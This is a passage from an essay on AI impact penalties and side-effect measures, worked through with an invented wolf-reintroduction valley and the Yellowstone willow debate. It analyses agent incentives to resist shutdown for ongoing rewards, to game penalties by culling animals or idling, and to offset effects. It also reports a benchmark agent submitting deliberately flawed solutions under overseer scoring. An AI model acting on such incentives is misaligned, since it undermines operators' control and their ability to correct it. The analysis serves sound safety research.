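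The designer could instead make the reward proportional to recovery, for example 0.1 points a year for every percentage point of willow above the original 10%. At 30% this gives the same 2 points, and at 45% it gives 3.5, so the agent gains from further recovery. But it also gains from going too far. If willow would cover 60% of a valley with no elk, an agent that brought in no wolves and shot every elk would receive 5 points a year and lose 1.5 to the penalty. Its net reward of 3.5 would be more than three times what it received for the thriving valley. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want to limit the task reward to a level the AI can come close to without much difficulty, so that it never accepts a large penalty for a large gain. A limit is sensible, but recovery beyond it would again add no reward.

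The third objection is that yearly rewards would give the agent a motive to avoid shutdown. An agent that has already collected a single reward loses nothing when somebody switches it off. In the valley it would even gain, since the yearly penalties would stop. But an agent that earns a net 0.4 points a year would lose 19.6 points if somebody shut it down after the first year of a fifty-year project. Slow recoveries need larger rewards, which would make the motive stronger.

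A yearly reward gives the agent a reason to stay in charge whether or not the valley still needs it. This is especially awkward for rewilding, because people are supposed to reduce their control once the ecosystem can sustain itself, so switching off the agent is part of a successful project.

### Restarting the baseline instead

Vika's alternative, which restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, avoids this last problem. Once the agent has received its only reward, it has no later reward to lose in a shutdown.

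In the proposal, the last rewarded state is only the point from which the forecast of inaction begins. A newsletter summary initially said that the agent compares the world with that state directly, which Vika corrected. In the valley, the mistaken version would fix the baseline at 20 wolves. If the pack grew to 30, the agent would be penalized 0.5 × λ a year and could avoid the penalty by culling. In the correct version, the baseline includes any growth that would have happened anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no reason to interfere.

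Combining the restart with a yearly payment would be a mistake, because the baseline would then restart every year, and each new baseline would include the consequences of whatever the agent had already set in motion. If the agent had not yet provided guard dogs, the loss of 100 sheep would be part of the forecast, and saving them would count as a deviation of 0.2. This is the same failure as under the stepwise baseline, but with year-long steps. The restart therefore works for a restoration with a single, recognizable moment of success, which many restorations don't have.

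### Setting the weight by measurement

Recent work tries to take the guesswork out of λ by adjusting it while the agent is running. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from attainable utility preservation but replace its measure of what the agent could achieve with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be weaker AI models. At each step the agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Every overseer scores every action. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all the overseers, of how far its score differs from the fallback's, and the agent takes the action with the best value after subtracting λ times the penalty. Somebody then reports a loss between 0 and 1 for the harm done, and the system updates the weight:

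**new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)**

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious when harm exceeds α and gradually less cautious after harmless steps.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions the average loss is at most

**α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T**

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The result needs no assumption about what situations come up, even if an adversary picks them. It does need the fallback to be harmless.

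In their experiments, the observed rates stayed close to the targets. On 300 software repair tasks, where the main agent's most thorough solution was often deliberately flawed, 5.0% of solutions were flawed with a 5% target and 17.0% with a 20% target, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But the agent with a 5% target solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the unconstrained agent and 12.0% for always taking the fallback. In a text adventure game, however, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

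In one of their tests, which comes close to ecology, an agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and harms whatever lives in the squares it enters. With a fixed λ, the agent waited too long in winter and still did a lot of damage in summer. The calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 instead of 62 at nearly the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% against 22.5%). But in the sample runs that the paper compares in detail, the calibrated agent did slightly more harm in total, 116 units against 107. It did 61 in summer and 55 in winter, while the fixed agent did 88 and 19. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed anything, so the method controlled how often the agent did harm but not how much harm it did.

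The guarantee takes far too long to become useful for a wolf reintroduction. Suppose the agent makes one decision a year, starts at λ̄ and learns about each year's harm up to eight years later. Overman and Bayati show that this delay adds 8 to the top of the fraction, so the average loss could exceed the target by as much as 9/T. With a 10% target, the method guarantees only that the average loss over the first ten years will be no more than 100%. The guaranteed limit would take 180 years to come within five percentage points of the target. The method suits agents that make many similar decisions, and its designers say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

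The guarantee also depends on the agent being willing to do nothing. In a simpler version of the software test, the agent did nothing in 66% of cases at a 5% target. In the valley example, no value of λ produced a careful release. If the agent faced that choice in hundreds of valleys, with a 10% target and a loss of 1 for flattened willow, λ would settle near 5.8. The agent would carelessly restore about one valley in ten and leave the others alone, meeting the target without ever doing what the designer wanted. The calculation would also treat leaving a valley to decline as harmless.

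Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for side effects on language models that were told about it in their instructions. Two agents worked on separate programming tasks in shared code. One often needed a change that only the other could make. The obvious version of that change broke a third team's software, but there was always a careful version that broke nothing. The agents earned 10 points for every test their own work passed, and under the penalty they both lost 10 for every third-team test that failed. Two other groups of agents faced no penalty but received reports of what had broken on the previous task. One group's reports also traced the damage to the exact change that caused it. The last column multiplies the share of tasks on which the agent helped by the share of that help that did no harm.

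| Condition | Tasks on which the agent helped | Share of that help that did harm | Tasks with harmless help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 43% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 54% |
| Reports of damage | 82.5% | 25.5% | 61% |
| Reports that also traced the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 69% |

The penalty reduced both harm and help. Some of the lost help was useful. In one case, an agent had safely extended how long a single service kept its logs, but under the penalty it approved the same change and then didn't make it. Harmless help still became more common overall, because agents often switched to the careful version of a change. Telling agents what they had broken worked better than the penalty, because it reduced harm by about as much and the agents helped more often.

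This is encouraging for penalties, but their penalty applied only when the agents broke the third team's software, which tests could detect, and not when they changed the code. It was therefore not an impact penalty in the sense used so far. The equivalent in the valley would penalize the loss of sheep and ignore the fall in elk, and somebody would first have to write a test that treats the two differently.

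## Can the consequences of the goal be exempted from the penalty?

Under the simplest rule, the designer lists the things the agent may change, and the penalty counts only changes to anything else. More elaborate rules exempt all consequences of the goal, or whatever would have accompanied the same success had it happened without the agent. All of these rules change which effects the penalty counts and leave the task reward unchanged.

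### Exempting variables by name

Researchers in automated planning, whose software works out a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal, build such a list into their definition of a side effect. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, study plans in a world that several independent agents share. Their definition counts a fact about that world as a side effect if the plan makes it true and it was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines a side effect more simply, as a change the AI's actions make that nobody specified in the objective.

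*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) makes no such exemption and counts every fact that differs between start and finish. In its example, a truck has to deliver two packages. One plan leaves the truck somewhere new and changes six facts. Another returns the truck to its starting place and changes only the four facts that any successful plan must change, which are the packages' old and new locations. Exempting the two goal facts would lower both counts by two, so the second plan's count would still be two lower than the first's.

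An exemption for the goal therefore makes no difference to a planner that must deliver the packages and only chooses how, but it matters to an agent that can also refuse the job or undo the delivery afterwards.

The same is true in the invented valley. Suppose the agent can also fence the willow, which keeps the elk out and lets the willow cover 30% of the ground while the elk feed elsewhere. Or it could shoot every elk, after which willow would cover 60%. The table gives each plan's yearly deviation from the inaction baseline.

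| Exempt variables | Fence the willow | Release wolves | Shoot every elk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Willow | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Willow and wolves | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no exemption, the fence costs 1.4 less than the wolves. Exempting the willow makes the fence free, but the wolves still cost 1.4 more. So the agent builds the fence, and it has no motive to take it down later. The exemption has solved the offsetting problem for a project the designer didn't want, because no predator returns and no food web recovers. (If the designer really cared about nothing except willow, the fence would be the better plan, and the penalty would have done its job.)

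If the designer exempts the wolves as well, building the fence still incurs a smaller penalty than releasing wolves, because wolves reduce the number of elk. But once the elk are exempt too, the penalty covers nothing in the valley, so shooting every elk or flattening the willow to build pens is penalized as little as releasing wolves. The elk have to be exempt because their decline is how the wolves help the willow, yet they are also what a designer would most want to protect from a careless agent.

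A more careful designer could exempt a particular change instead of a whole variable, by comparing the valley with one that has 20 wolves, 600 elk and 30% willow. The wolf release would then incur no penalty, the fence a penalty of 1.4 and the shooting 1.9, which ranks the three actions correctly. The method works because the designer of an invented valley knows exactly how it will turn out.

The blog post *low impact versus low side effects* warns that, with baselines of this kind, nobody can be confident that the AI can get close to the desired world, and an AI that falls short will trade one shortfall against another in ways people may not like. Suppose the real valley settles at 12 wolves, 800 elk and 20% willow, a deviation of 0.7. If shooting 200 elk raised the willow to 30% but left food for only 10 wolves, the deviation would fall to 0.5. The AI would then keep culling elk every year,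 even though the valley was supposed to run itself.

For office software, lists work much better. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the list for each task names the tool, the action, the object and the fields the agent may change, so an agent told to cancel one meeting in a weekly series is not allowed to cancel the whole series. Three annotators who had not worked on the benchmark checked a sample of the disputed changes. They agreed with the list on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they reached no clear majority on some others. If a request was ambiguous, the list was empty and the agent was supposed to ask first, but the models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of those runs.

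This is feasible in a calendar because the permitted action and its effect are nearly the same. But permission to open the gate of a wolf release pen covers only that one act by the agent, and everything that follows depends on what the wolves do.

### Exempting whatever follows from the goal

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, to decide which effects the agent may offset. They would stop the agent from interfering with the "children" of the goal state, the things its arrows point to, and let it offset anything else. This rule handles the standard examples well. The agent must leave longer lives alone because they follow from a cancer cure, but it may close an open front door, since that doesn't follow from having bought the shopping.

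In the valley, arrows run from wolves to elk, from elk to willow, and from willow to the warblers that nest in it. Another arrow runs from wolves to sheep. Which effects are exempt from the penalty depends on where in this chain the designer puts the goal. In the table, the goal and everything downstream of it count as exempt.

| Effect | Goal is willow at 30% | Goal is an established wolf pack | What the designer wants |
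|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves stay | Not exempt | Exempt | Keep |
| Elk decline | Not exempt | Exempt | Keep |
| Willow recovers | Exempt | Exempt | Keep |
| Warblers return | Exempt | Exempt | Keep |
| Ranchers lose sheep | Not exempt | Exempt | Prevent |
| Pens flatten willow | Not exempt | Not exempt | Prevent |

If the goal is the willow, the penalty for wolves and missing elk is 1.4 a year, so the agent builds the fence. If the goal is the wolves, the restoration carries no penalty, but neither do the sheep losses, so the agent has no reason to provide guard dogs. Neither column matches the designer's wishes. Taking "children" literally, as the things one arrow away, makes matters worse, because if the goal is the wolf pack, the dead sheep are exempt and the willow, two arrows away, is not.

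The rule exempts even more effects as time passes. Causal graphs of this kind can't contain loops, so the designer has to draw each year separately. This year's willow feeds next year's elk, which feed the following year's wolves, which kill sheep. Within a few years, the willow's recovery affects nearly everything in the valley, and the entries in the first column change to "exempt" one after another.

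Lindner and colleagues propose the idea as a research direction and say that extending it to tasks without a distinct goal state is an open problem. The idea also requires a causal graph of the valley, and ecologists still disagree about how strong some of the causal links are.

Another option is to sort effects by the path that leads to them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the example of content recommendation systems that can score well by making their users' tastes more predictable. The designer marks part of the world, such as those tastes, as "delicate". The agent calculates its reward as if that part had stayed as it would have been under a default action. Changing users' tastes earns the agent nothing, so it has no incentive to try.

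If wolves could settle in the valley only once the sheep were gone, the designer could mark the sheep as delicate. The agent would then calculate its reward as though the sheep were still there, so it would gain nothing by removing them.

But the same treatment can't protect the elk. The wolves help the willow only through their effect on the elk, so an agent that gets no credit for changes in elk numbers gets no credit for releasing wolves. The method removes the agent's motive to use something as a means, but people disagree about whether the elk's decline is a harm that serves as a means or simply the way the restoration works.

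Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent may still affect the delicate part by accident. Their method is safe only where accidental changes are unlikely to do much damage, which isn't the case for a flock of sheep next to a new wolf pack. Nobody can measure these path-specific effects by experiment unless they take a single step, so the agent has to compute them in a model of the world.

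On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna was unsure about causal exemptions in general. She said the good effects that follow from a goal can be hard to separate from side effects. One example was an agent that builds a polluting nuclear power plant. The plant causes the pollution just as a cure causes longer lives, but people want the agent to clean up the pollution.

### Comparing with a lucky success

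Armstrong and Levinstein use a different penalty, which compares the agent's success with the same success achieved without it. They imagine an AI that switches on only if a signal gets through a wire, with a tiny chance that the signal fails. A low-impact AI should leave the world much the same whether or not the signal arrives. Applied strictly, this requirement rules out doing anything useful, so they compare only cases where the goal is achieved.

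Their example is an AI that gives stock-market advice. If its owners multiply their fortune by ten within a year, they announce that the advice was good. If the AI never switches on, something else in the box sends a message instead, perhaps a chatbot or a random selector, and now and then its advice will happen to be excellent. The penalty is then the largest difference, over all descriptions *w* of the world, between two probabilities:

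**R = max |P(w | AI on, success announced) − P(w | AI off, success announced)|**

The penalty doesn't apply to making the AI's owners rich, because they are rich in both cases, but it would apply to taking over the stock exchange, since that doesn't usually happen when someone gets a lucky tip.

The comparison is reassuring only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. If it were almost impossible, it would occur only in the few worlds where something bizarre had happened, and resembling those worlds would be no sign of safety. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest fixing the probability in advance. For example, success could mean picking the stock that beats all the others in a set of a thousand. The AI would recommend a stock if it were on, and a random draw would choose one if it were off, so the chance of success without the AI would be 1 in 1,000. They call such an AI a "probability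 pump" because it makes likely what people might have managed anyway.

This suits the valley surprisingly well. Suppose wolves live in the next mountain range and occasionally cross over, and that success means breeding wolves and 30% willow, so the fence would not count as success. When wolves return by themselves, the elk decline, the willow recovers and the pack spreads. The agent would not be penalized for any of these changes, but it would be penalized for willow flattened under release pens, because wolves that walk in don't need pens.

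However, the result depends heavily on what counts as success. Suppose the announcement mentions only the willow, and that without the agent there is a 1% chance that wolves arrive and a 4% chance that disease wipes out the elk, with willow recovering in either case. Given a recovery without the agent, there is an 80% probability that disease caused it and a 20% probability that wolves did. If the descriptions record only the numbers of wolves and elk, an agent that releases wolves has a penalty of 0.8, because it makes certain an outcome that would otherwise have a probability of 0.2. An agent that kills all the elk has a penalty of only 0.2, so the rule favours killing the elk over releasing wolves.

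If no wolves live within reach, a designer could borrow the idea of the random draw. A wildlife agency could write a hundred release plans, each of which it would be willing to carry out, and pick one by lot if the AI stayed off. If the AI were on, it would pick the plan most likely to work. This looks like the most promising exemption so far, because it permits a large change and still penalizes anything the AI adds to the plan.

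It also penalizes improvements. If ranchers normally lose 100 sheep after a successful release, the agent incurs no penalty for those losses, but preventing them with guard dogs counts as a deviation of 0.2. The agency could include guard dogs in every plan, but then the agency would be deciding which side effects are acceptable, and the penalty would only enforce that decision.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe splitting a job between two AIs. One supplies the horizontal coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and the other supplies the vertical. Each is designed to evaluate only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI's impact is scored as low, even though together they hit the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other, which would be hard to prevent if both worked in the same valley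 for years.

### Paint that copies itself

Arbital's page on low impact explains why any exemption is likely to be too narrow or too wide. In its example of what happens without an exemption, an AI that cures cancer also kills enough people to keep the death rate constant. In a milder version, an AI that has to paint all cars pink obscures people's vision so that nobody notices the new colour.

The natural fix is to exempt from the penalty whatever follows from completing the task. The penalty would then not apply when people notice their pink cars or when a cancer cure lowers death rates. But suppose the AI paints the cars with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is pink. The exemption would cover this copying too, because it also follows from completing the task. Arbital raises the same problem with the cancer cure, which might replicate and consume the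 biosphere.

Self-copying paint is easy to recognize as a side effect because nobody who asks for pink cars wants the paint to multiply. A designer might therefore add a rule against anything that multiplies after the task is done. But if the task is to reintroduce wolves, that rule would forbid the goal, since people want the wolves to breed and spread. The rule would allow a pack that failed to breed, even though the restoration would then have failed.

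Dropping the rule would allow unwanted side effects as well as the wolves. Suppose the released wolves carry a parasite that spreads to the ranchers' dogs. Like the wolves, the parasite arrives with the release, multiplies without help and crosses into the next valley. A count of new organisms, a causal graph and a test for self-replication would all put the two in the same class, because the relevant difference is that people want the wolves and not the parasite.

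### Does the line depend on what people value?

Behind this example lies a general argument, which takes five steps:

1. The agent must leave some large effects in place, because they are the reason people wanted the task done.
2. It must prevent or repair other effects that may be just as large.
3. No property that a designer can state without mentioning what people want will separate the effects to keep from the effects to prevent.
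4. A rule that separates them therefore has to include information about what people want.
5. Designers turned to impact measures so that they would not have to supply that information.

If this argument is right, an exemption can work only by giving up the main advantage of an impact measure. The first two steps seem to hold for any restoration, and the fourth follows from the first three. The argument could fail at the third step, if a suitable property does exist, or at the fifth, if impact measures were not meant to do that much.

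The chemical plant example supports the third step in a simple setting, since you can't tell poison from oxygen by the mass of the waste. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned an even simpler case, which she credited to Stuart Armstrong. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, perhaps nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill matters. The robot's movement and the splash are the same in both cases.

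Examples like these show that particular properties fail, but not that every property must. Arbital's page leaves open that someone might find one that works, and it considers a candidate. Perhaps the penalty should exempt the *typical* consequences of completing a task and count only the unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, whereas very few involve paint that replicates.

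To apply this, the designer has to count the ways of doing the task. Suppose nine fence designs and one plan for releasing wolves would each restore the willow. The elk decline in only one of the ten, so their decline counts as unusual and the agent incurs the penalty. If the designer instead lists the wolf plan separately for each of 90 possible release sites, the elk decline in 90 of 99 ways, and their decline counts as typical even though nothing about the valley has changed.

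Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison is a more exact version of the same proposal because it replaces this arbitrary counting with the probabilities of what would happen without the AI. But a second objection from Arbital applies to both versions. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should prevent any release of radioactivity, even if shutdowns typically cause some. Similarly, ranchers would probably lose some sheep under most ways of returning wolves, so those losses would be exempt and using guard dogs to prevent them would be the anomaly. The designer could penalize only results that are *worse* than typical, but judging what is worse depends on what people want.

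### Benefits nobody planned

Exemptions also have to account for unexpected benefits. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the AI in the chemical plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Very good surprises may be unlikely in such a plant, as they concede, but they are part of the appeal of an open-ended rewilding project.

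Suppose ten beavers unexpectedly follow the willow back into the valley and dam the stream. If the designer measures beavers and divides their number by 10, the beavers add 1.0 to the yearly deviation, as much as the wolves. A list of exempt variables wouldn't include them, because the designer wrote it before anyone thought of beavers. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would then gain by trapping them.

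The causal rule does better here. The beavers came because of the willow, so they are exempt whether or not anyone foresaw them. But the rule also exempts whatever the beavers do, whether their dams keep the stream running through a dry summer or flood the only road to a ranch. A designer who wanted the agent to protect the road would have to say so.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure needs to account for the value of a side effect. Attainable utility preservation could do this, because the designer chooses which other goals the agent should keep achievable and could choose goals that reflect what people care about. But how to specify those goals well enough remains an open problem, and the designer can get them wrong as easily as the original reward.

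### How much would the designer have to specify?

The fifth step of the argument is easier to attack, because an impact measure could need some information about human values without needing all of it. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that ignores values entirely probably can't be useful, a point she attributed to Rohin Shah. She didn't think this made impact measures pointless. A designer could build preferences into the choice of what to measure or the weights on different options. A separate term for low impact might still make the agent's reward easier for people to understand. She was not certain that this approach would be easier than teaching the agent human values in general.

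*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, another blog post, is more optimistic. It argues that people would tell a low-impact agent not to smash vases needlessly and to ignore convection currents in the air, whatever their politics, morals or culture. One simple set of preferences could therefore serve people who disagree about nearly everything else, and it should be much easier to define than a full account of what is good.

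Impact measures can also be used to contain a powerful AI, which requires even less information about values. *low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of the average temperature on Venus. An agent trying to avoid harm while curing cancer should hardly care if it warms Venus by one degree. But if the goal is containment, that warming is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. The measured variables don't have to matter to anyone, so long as a dangerous AI couldn't avoid disturbing them. The designer then has to allow the intended change through a specific loophole, such as the announcement of success.

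In the valley, a measure built for containment could show that the agent had not moved stock prices or the climate while returning wolves, but it would not help with elk, sheep or willow. The simple preferences that everyone shares would cover a bit more, since ranchers and conservationists could presumably agree that the agent shouldn't flatten willow just to shorten its walk. They might well disagree about the elk. A conservationist may see the loss of 400 elk as a sign that the recovery is working, while a neighbour who makes a living from elk hunts sees it as damage. The designer has no shared preference to write down on that question, so someone has to decide, perhaps the operators, after the agent reports every large effect to them, which is Arbital's fallback.

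## What would the ecosystem have done without the intervention?

Even if everyone agreed on which changes count as damage, the designer would still have to know which of them the agent caused. That requires comparing the valley with a baseline, but a degraded ecosystem usually keeps changing while the agent works.

So far, the invented valley has changed only when the agent acted. Suppose instead that, without wolves, the willow keeps dying back, from 10% of the ground to 2% in ten years, while the elk stay at 1,000. The designer can compare the valley with its starting state or with this forecast. An ecologist might prefer a reference state, which could be historical, such as the valley in 1880, with 25 wolves, 500 elk and 50% willow. It could also be what a hotter, drier climate is likely to support in 2080, perhaps 15 wolves, 600 elk and 20% willow. The table gives the deviation in year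 ten, with the same divisors as before.

| Compared with | Valley left alone | Valley with wolves | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.08 | 1.60 | +1.52 |
| Inaction | 0 | 1.68 | +1.68 |
| The valley in 1880 | 2.23 | 0.55 | −1.68 |
| The valley in 2080 | 1.33 | 0.35 | −0.98 |

The release is a large impact compared with the starting state or inaction, but a repair compared with the reference states of 1880 or 2080. Measuring against 1880 can also give a different result from measuring against 2080. If the agent piped in water and raised the willow from 30% to 50%, the deviation from 1880 would fall from 0.55 to 0.35, and the deviation from 2080 would rise from 0.35 to 0.55.

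Ecologists have not settled on a reference state either. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* describes even apparent wilderness as compromised relative to a "deep-time norm", so 1880 may already be far too late. *Uncooling the planet* uses the distant past as a first guide to which animals to bring back, but proposes screening them for traits such as heat tolerance and a flexible diet, because the climate that shaped the old ecosystems is disappearing. *Rewilding in the face of climate change* also expects historical baselines to become less relevant as templates. *Enablers and obstacles for implementing rewilding pathways in socio-ecological systems* contrasts rewilding with attempts to recreate a native reference baseline, so a designer who followed it would have no figures to put in the formula.

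A reference state would also change what the penalty is for. The penalty would cover every difference between the valley and its state in 1880, including roads and ranches the agent had nothing to do with, and the agent would gain by removing them. This would give the agent a second task, much bigger than returning wolves.

It seems better for a designer to use a comparison with inaction to work out what the agent changed, and a comparison with a reference state to judge whether the change was for the better. *Quantifying the impacts of rewilding on ecosystem resilience to disturbances* (Selwyn, Lázaro-González and colleagues, 2025) uses the two comparisons in this way. Its reference state is the condition people want the ecosystem to keep or regain after a disturbance such as a fire or an invasion. To find out what rewilding contributed, Selwyn and colleagues compare a rewilded area with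 an area that suffered the same disturbance but wasn't rewilded. Good comparisons are scarce, however. They found 879 papers and could use only 42, and one common reason for rejecting a paper was that it had no area without rewilding to compare with.

### Sushi on a belt and trees on a hillside

The starting-state baseline has another problem, interference, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 with another conveyor belt. This one carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way, so the task gives it no reason to touch the sushi. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

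With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalized. It avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which leaves the person hungry. Under the inaction and stepwise baselines, every measure came close to a perfect score, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

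One measure passed with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. Its penalty depends on whether the agent can still return to the starting state. In this world the agent never can, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does and doesn't affect its choices.

The ecological counterpart is an agent that halts natural succession, in which shrubs and then trees take over open ground. Suppose farmers abandon a hillside and an agent has to count the birds there for thirty years. If tree cover grows by two percentage points a year, the deviation from the starting state reaches 0.6, although the agent has only counted birds. It could reduce its penalty by pulling up saplings or bringing in goats, an incentive that the inaction baseline removes.

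Some people would want the goats, though. Nogués-Bravo, Simberloff and colleagues (2016), in *Rewilding is the new Pandora's box in conservation*, describe mountains in Mediterranean Europe where forest has spread over abandoned farmland for 70 years. The trees use so much water that reservoirs hold less for people, and the risk of fire can rise too. An agent with an inaction baseline would be penalized for keeping the reservoirs full but not for letting them fall.

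The declining valley has the same problem. By year ten, an agent that only guards the last willows, and so keeps them at 10%, has deviated from inaction by 0.08. Like an agent that holds back the forest, it prevents a change that would otherwise have happened, and the two cases differ only in what people want.

### When small causes have large effects

An inaction baseline also assumes that someone can forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing. In many systems a tiny disturbance grows until the whole future looks different, so almost anything the agent does has a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but many other small things could have done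 the same, and it would be odd to call making breakfast a high-impact action.

Lindner and colleagues point out that no value of λ then works well, because the penalty applies even to ordinary actions such as moving around and doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change. A better forecaster worsens the problem, since an agent that can trace more of the consequences of each step is penalized for more of them. Coarser measurements, such as counting the herd instead of tracking each elk, help only a little, because the weather is also chaotic and affects the size of the herd.

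A better remedy may be to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Suppose a late blizzard catches the elk on high ground in half of all possible decades, leaving 700, and misses them in the other half, leaving 1,000. The agent drives a truck through the valley and startles a few animals. In a detailed simulation with the truck, the blizzard catches the herd, and in one without the truck it doesn't. Comparing those two histories gives a deviation of 0.3, nearly the 0.4 for the elk that the wolves removed in the original example. But if the chance of ending up with 700 elk is 50% with or without the truck, the difference in probability is zero. If releasing wolves raises that chance to 90%, the difference is 0.4.

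Lindner and colleagues recommended this in 2021 and knew of no impact penalty that had implemented it. The idea needs more work before it would suit a valley, because a plain difference in probabilities ignores severity. If the wolves brought a disease that raised the chance of losing the whole herd from 1% to 3%, the difference would be only 0.02, so the designer would have to weight each outcome by how bad it was.

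The method also penalizes an agent less when it knows less. Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent should consider only the impact it can predict, and Armstrong and Levinstein see an advantage in an AI's limited foresight, because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. That is reasonable when the worry is an AI trying to take over the world, but in ecology accidental effects are often the ones to worry about. Nogués-Bravo and colleagues report that seven bison went to a Danish forest in 2012 without proper deworming, and that liver parasites killed three of them in 2015. An agent that didn't know about liver parasites would have predicted no difference from them and received no penalty for the deaths.

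*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) estimates an agent's influence by starting several copies of a simulated world from the same state. Each copy gets a different first action, but all get the same random events and the same later actions, so whatever they have in common cancels out. In tests on simulated machines such as a walker, with 64 irrelevant background variables mixed into everything the model observed, this method ranked actions better than predicting each future in full. But no action could affect the background variables, and the runs lasted only 12 steps. In the valley with the blizzard, two copies with the same random events could still diverge because of the truck.

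*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses repeated runs instead. The agent runs N times under an ordinary policy and N times with random actions, with starting conditions drawn from the same range. A statistical test then identifies which variables behave differently between the two sets. In the valley, 20 runs of each kind, at ten years per run, would take 400 years of observation. The test would identify which variables the agent can influence, but not how large its effects are.

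Nobody can copy or restart a real valley, so ecologists have to work out what would have happened there without a particular event. The return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park shows how much they can determine.

### Thirty years of wolves in Yellowstone

By the 1920s, people had eliminated wolves from the park and greatly reduced its cougars. Elk then browsed the streamside willows so heavily that beavers ran short of food and building material. People also trapped too many beavers, and the animals were gone from this part of the park by the 1940s, according to The Wildlife Society. Without beaver dams, the streams cut down into their beds and the floodplains dried out. Wolves returned in 1995 and 1996. Since then, elk have declined and many willows have grown, and the question is how much of that growth the wolves caused.

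Tom Hobbs, David Cooper and colleagues at Colorado State University ran the experiment that comes closest to an answer. They used a factorial design, fencing some willows to keep out elk and bison and building imitation beaver dams on some streams to raise the water table, so that willows had a fence, a dam, both or neither. *Reintroduced carnivores’ impacts on ecosystems are still coming into focus* reports that after 20 years, willows with both had grown faster than those in any other group. Hobbs and Cooper concluded in 2024 that returning the predators had produced only a weak trophic cascade. The Ecological Society of America's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems* summarizes their explanation that the valley bottoms had settled into an alternative state, grassland instead of willow and beaver ponds, which persisted after the predators came back.

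Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. They took the heights that Cooper and Hobbs had recorded on 25 unfenced plots and converted them into crown volume, the space that a plant's stems and leaves take up. They argued that volume reflects a plant's total growth better than height does. The conversion came from a study of about fifty other willows:

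**ln(volume in m³) = 3.2511 × ln(height in m) − 1.1763**

In this formula, volume rises with slightly more than the cube of height, so a plant that doubles in height has about 9.5 times the volume. The middle row of the table applies the formula to a plant of average height. The bottom row gives the published average over all plants, which is higher because a few tall willows add a lot of volume.

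| | 2001 | 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height | 92 cm | 192 cm | 109% |
| Volume of a plant of average height | 0.24 m³ | 2.6 m³ | about 1,000% |
| Average volume of all plants | 0.3 m³ | 4.8 m³ | about 1,500% |

Ripple and colleagues originally ranked the last figure above 82% of the 114 results in a worldwide meta-analysis of trophic cascades. Their critics say it ranks above about 98% of them, citing a correction that Ripple and colleagues published in August 2025.

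Those critics include Cooper himself. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, call the volume figures circular. The study behind the formula calculated volume from height and two canopy widths, so they argue that a close match between volume and height was guaranteed. This slightly overstates the problem, because the widths were measured. If wide and narrow willows were equally common at every height, volume would rise in proportion to height and not with its cube. The formula therefore contains real information about how willows spread as they grow. But that information comes from other plants, and nobody measured widths on the 25 plots, so the 1,500% figure adds no evidence about those willows beyond their heights.

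Their other objections are harder to answer:

- Only 22 of the plots had measurements in 2020, and only three of those also had measurements from 2001. Much of the apparent growth could come from comparing different places.
- The formula assumes a dome-shaped crown and suits willows that animals have barely browsed. On these plots, elk and bison typically browsed more than a quarter of the shoots each year.
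- The worldwide meta-analysis assumes that plants have finished responding to the change in predators, whereas Yellowstone's willows are still changing.
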